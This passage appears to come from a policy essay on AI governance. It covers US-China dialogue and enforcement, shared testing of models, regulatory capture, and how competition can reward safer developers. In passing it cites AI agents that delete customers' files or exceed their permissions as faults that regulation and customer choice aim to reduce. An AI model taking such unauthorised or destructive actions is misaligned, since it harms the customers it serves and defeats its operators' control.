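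Enforcement is harder still because no court can fine the United States or China, so the main penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops complying too. That penalty deters cheating only if the cheater still has something to lose when the other side finds out. A country that expected a secret project to give it a decisive and permanent lead might accept it.

So far, the United States and China have set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They did this in September 2026, seven months after the American delegation at a summit in India called for "the rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American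 one calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue sets no limit on development, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because two countries can't agree on a limit until they can measure the danger in the same way.

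Another weakness of relying on foresight is that countries can't learn by trial and error if a single failure could be catastrophic. Evolution arrived at policing after countless groups without it had failed, and Wilson's method also depends on comparing results, but a global agreement would have to work the first time. Countries can partly make up for this by testing rules on less dangerous systems and studying near misses, which is a good reason to report incidents.

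### The costs of suppressing competition

Rules meant to restrain large developers can protect them from smaller competitors, because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Illinois reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers from its audit requirement, but the exemption gives developers near the threshold a reason to stay below it and could leave a capable but careless newcomer unaudited.

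Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee. Governments depend on developers for technical knowledge, and officials may hope to work for these companies later. The accord gives the companies more influence by having them develop the industry's standards together. They know the technology best, but they also gain most from standards that they already meet and newcomers don't.

A common standard also leads developers to make similar mistakes. If every developer has to use the same safety test, there may be no lineage left to correct what the test misses, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as a low rate of unauthorised actions, and letting developers choose how to achieve it. Regulators would then need several different tests to check the result.

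Concentrated power may be the most serious drawback. An authority that could stop any training run in the world could also favour one country's developers or reserve the strongest models for itself. The one-world objection applies here too, because no rival could replace the authority if it became corrupt. Dividing its powers, publishing its decisions and letting its mandate expire unless countries renew it would reduce the danger, but each would also make it slower to act.

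Amodei's essay also proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of progress. Competing companies that agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply at their customers' expense. A government could grant an exemption, but it would then have to judge whether a delay served safety or profits.

### Competition worth keeping

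Competition improves safety when customers suffer from a fault, can detect it and can switch to another developer. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to fix an agent that deletes customers' files. Rules against competition are easiest to justify where one of these conditions fails.

Some rules make competition safer without suppressing it. If developers publish comparable results on how often their agents exceed their permissions, customers can choose the more obedient agent. The covariance between obedience and success then rises, and selection among developers leaves less for the regulator to do. The transparency reports in Illinois could help, but only if developers measure the same behaviour in the same way, which the Senate's version of the bill doesn't require.

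Competition also produces information. If one developer spends 6% of its computing power on safety tests and another spends 10%, a regulator can see whether the extra testing prevents incidents. A minimum of 6% preserves that comparison and lets developers compete to do better. A rule that fixed spending at exactly 6% would end selection against safety spending, but it would also remove the comparison needed to find out whether 6% was enough.
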